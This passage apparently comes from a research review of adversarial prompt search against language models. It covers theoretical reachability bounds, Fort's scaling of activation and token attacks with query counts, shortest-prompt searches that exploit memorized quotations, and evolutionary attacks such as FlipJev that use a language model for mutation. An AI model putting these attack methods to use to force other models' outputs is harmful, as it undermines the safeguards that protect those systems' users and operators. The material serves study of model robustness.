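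Showing that an output is unreachable requires a proof. Bhargava and colleagues provide one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. Suppose the layer's output without a prompt has a component of size A at right angles to the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if A is greater than kγ, where γ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest allowed size of the prompt's token vectors. This threshold grows in proportion to k, so the result rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. It doesn't cover a whole model, which has many layers. *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 review, still describes the evidence as lower bounds from prompts that work and upper bounds from theory for self-attention.

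Other theoretical work examines whether every output has some input that produces it, a property called surjectivity. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a chain of surjective blocks is surjective, so researchers can study each part of a network separately. But a proof of surjectivity may rely on inputs that no prompt can create, since a prompt can contain only tokens from the vocabulary. Even when a suitable prompt exists, the proof doesn't show how many queries it would take to find it.

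### How control grows with the length of the string

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many output tokens an attacker can set exactly. The main experiments changed activations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. The longest string that the attack produced at least half the time followed

t_max = κa,

where a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls. The constant κ was about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and over 100 for one with 1.4 billion. Control of a single token's activations was therefore enough to set dozens of output tokens.

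This is consistent with the limit on short prompts, because activations carry much more information than tokens. In the smaller model, each token becomes 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, while choosing a token from the vocabulary supplies only about 16 bits. Fort also used gradients to find the changes, and an ordinary user can't set activations directly.

When Fort replaced the input tokens themselves in the smaller model, controlling one output token took about eight input tokens. Fort went through the input positions in order, tried all 50,304 tokens at each and kept the one that made the target string most likely. The table shows the input length at which half the attempts succeeded and the number of evaluations this implies. The last column assumes, unrealistically, that random prompts produce every string equally often.

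| Target length | Input tokens replaced | Evaluations | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 11.7 | 590,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 tokens | 16.7 | 840,000 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 tokens | 33.4 | 1.7 million | 6 × 10^18 |

As in the speech attacks, the search gets partial credit, here from the target string's probability, so the evaluations grow much more slowly than the random guesses. The method needs no gradients, so an attacker could use it on any model that returned those probabilities, although over half a million queries for one token would be very expensive. If the model returned only its text, most replacements would change nothing that the attacker could see.

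Fort's figure of eight input tokens per output token isn't a fundamental limit either. A counting argument gives a minimum of only about one, and a search that revised its earlier choices might need fewer than eight.

### Some strings are much easier than others

Schwarzschild and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that makes a model write a given string. For 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string. This is expected for any model with a vocabulary of this size, because by the counting argument at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt.

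They also found no shorter prompts for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. But a model with 1.4 billion parameters had shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations. Many of these quotations appeared repeatedly in its training data, so the prompt only had to trigger text already stored in the weights. An attacker who knows what a model has memorized can use that prior knowledge to pick easy targets.

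The main searches used gradients. A random search without gradients found slightly longer prompts but showed the same pattern across kinds of text, so the search method probably doesn't cause the differences between them.

### A language model as the mutation operator

An evolutionary search can also use a language model to make its mutations. It gives the model a good candidate and asks for a variation, instead of replacing words at random. The model's training acts as prior knowledge because it makes fluent and relevant changes much more likely than random ones.

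Suppose a candidate has ten words and the vocabulary has 30,000, so there are about 300,000 ways to replace one word. If 300 of them improve the fitness, random replacement takes about 1,000 queries to find one. If a language model proposes only 2,000 sensible replacements, and 100 of those improve the fitness, the search takes about 20 queries but misses the other 200 improvements. The model mostly steers the search, but it becomes a constraint if it never proposes a certain kind of text.

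Liu and colleagues chose simple word edits for FlipJev because a language model would write candidates more slowly than Jev could judge them. Their search made 2,000 queries in about two minutes, using six to eight parallel workers. If a language model took two seconds per candidate, eight workers would need more than eight minutes to write 2,000 candidates. The language model would still be worthwhile if the search then needed only a tenth as many candidates, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

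Simple edits can contain prior knowledge too. FlipJev's replacements and most of its insertions come from a list of about 110 words that the researchers chose in advance. Its edits also include random strings of characters, which a language model would rarely propose, and a few of these remained in the final suffixes.
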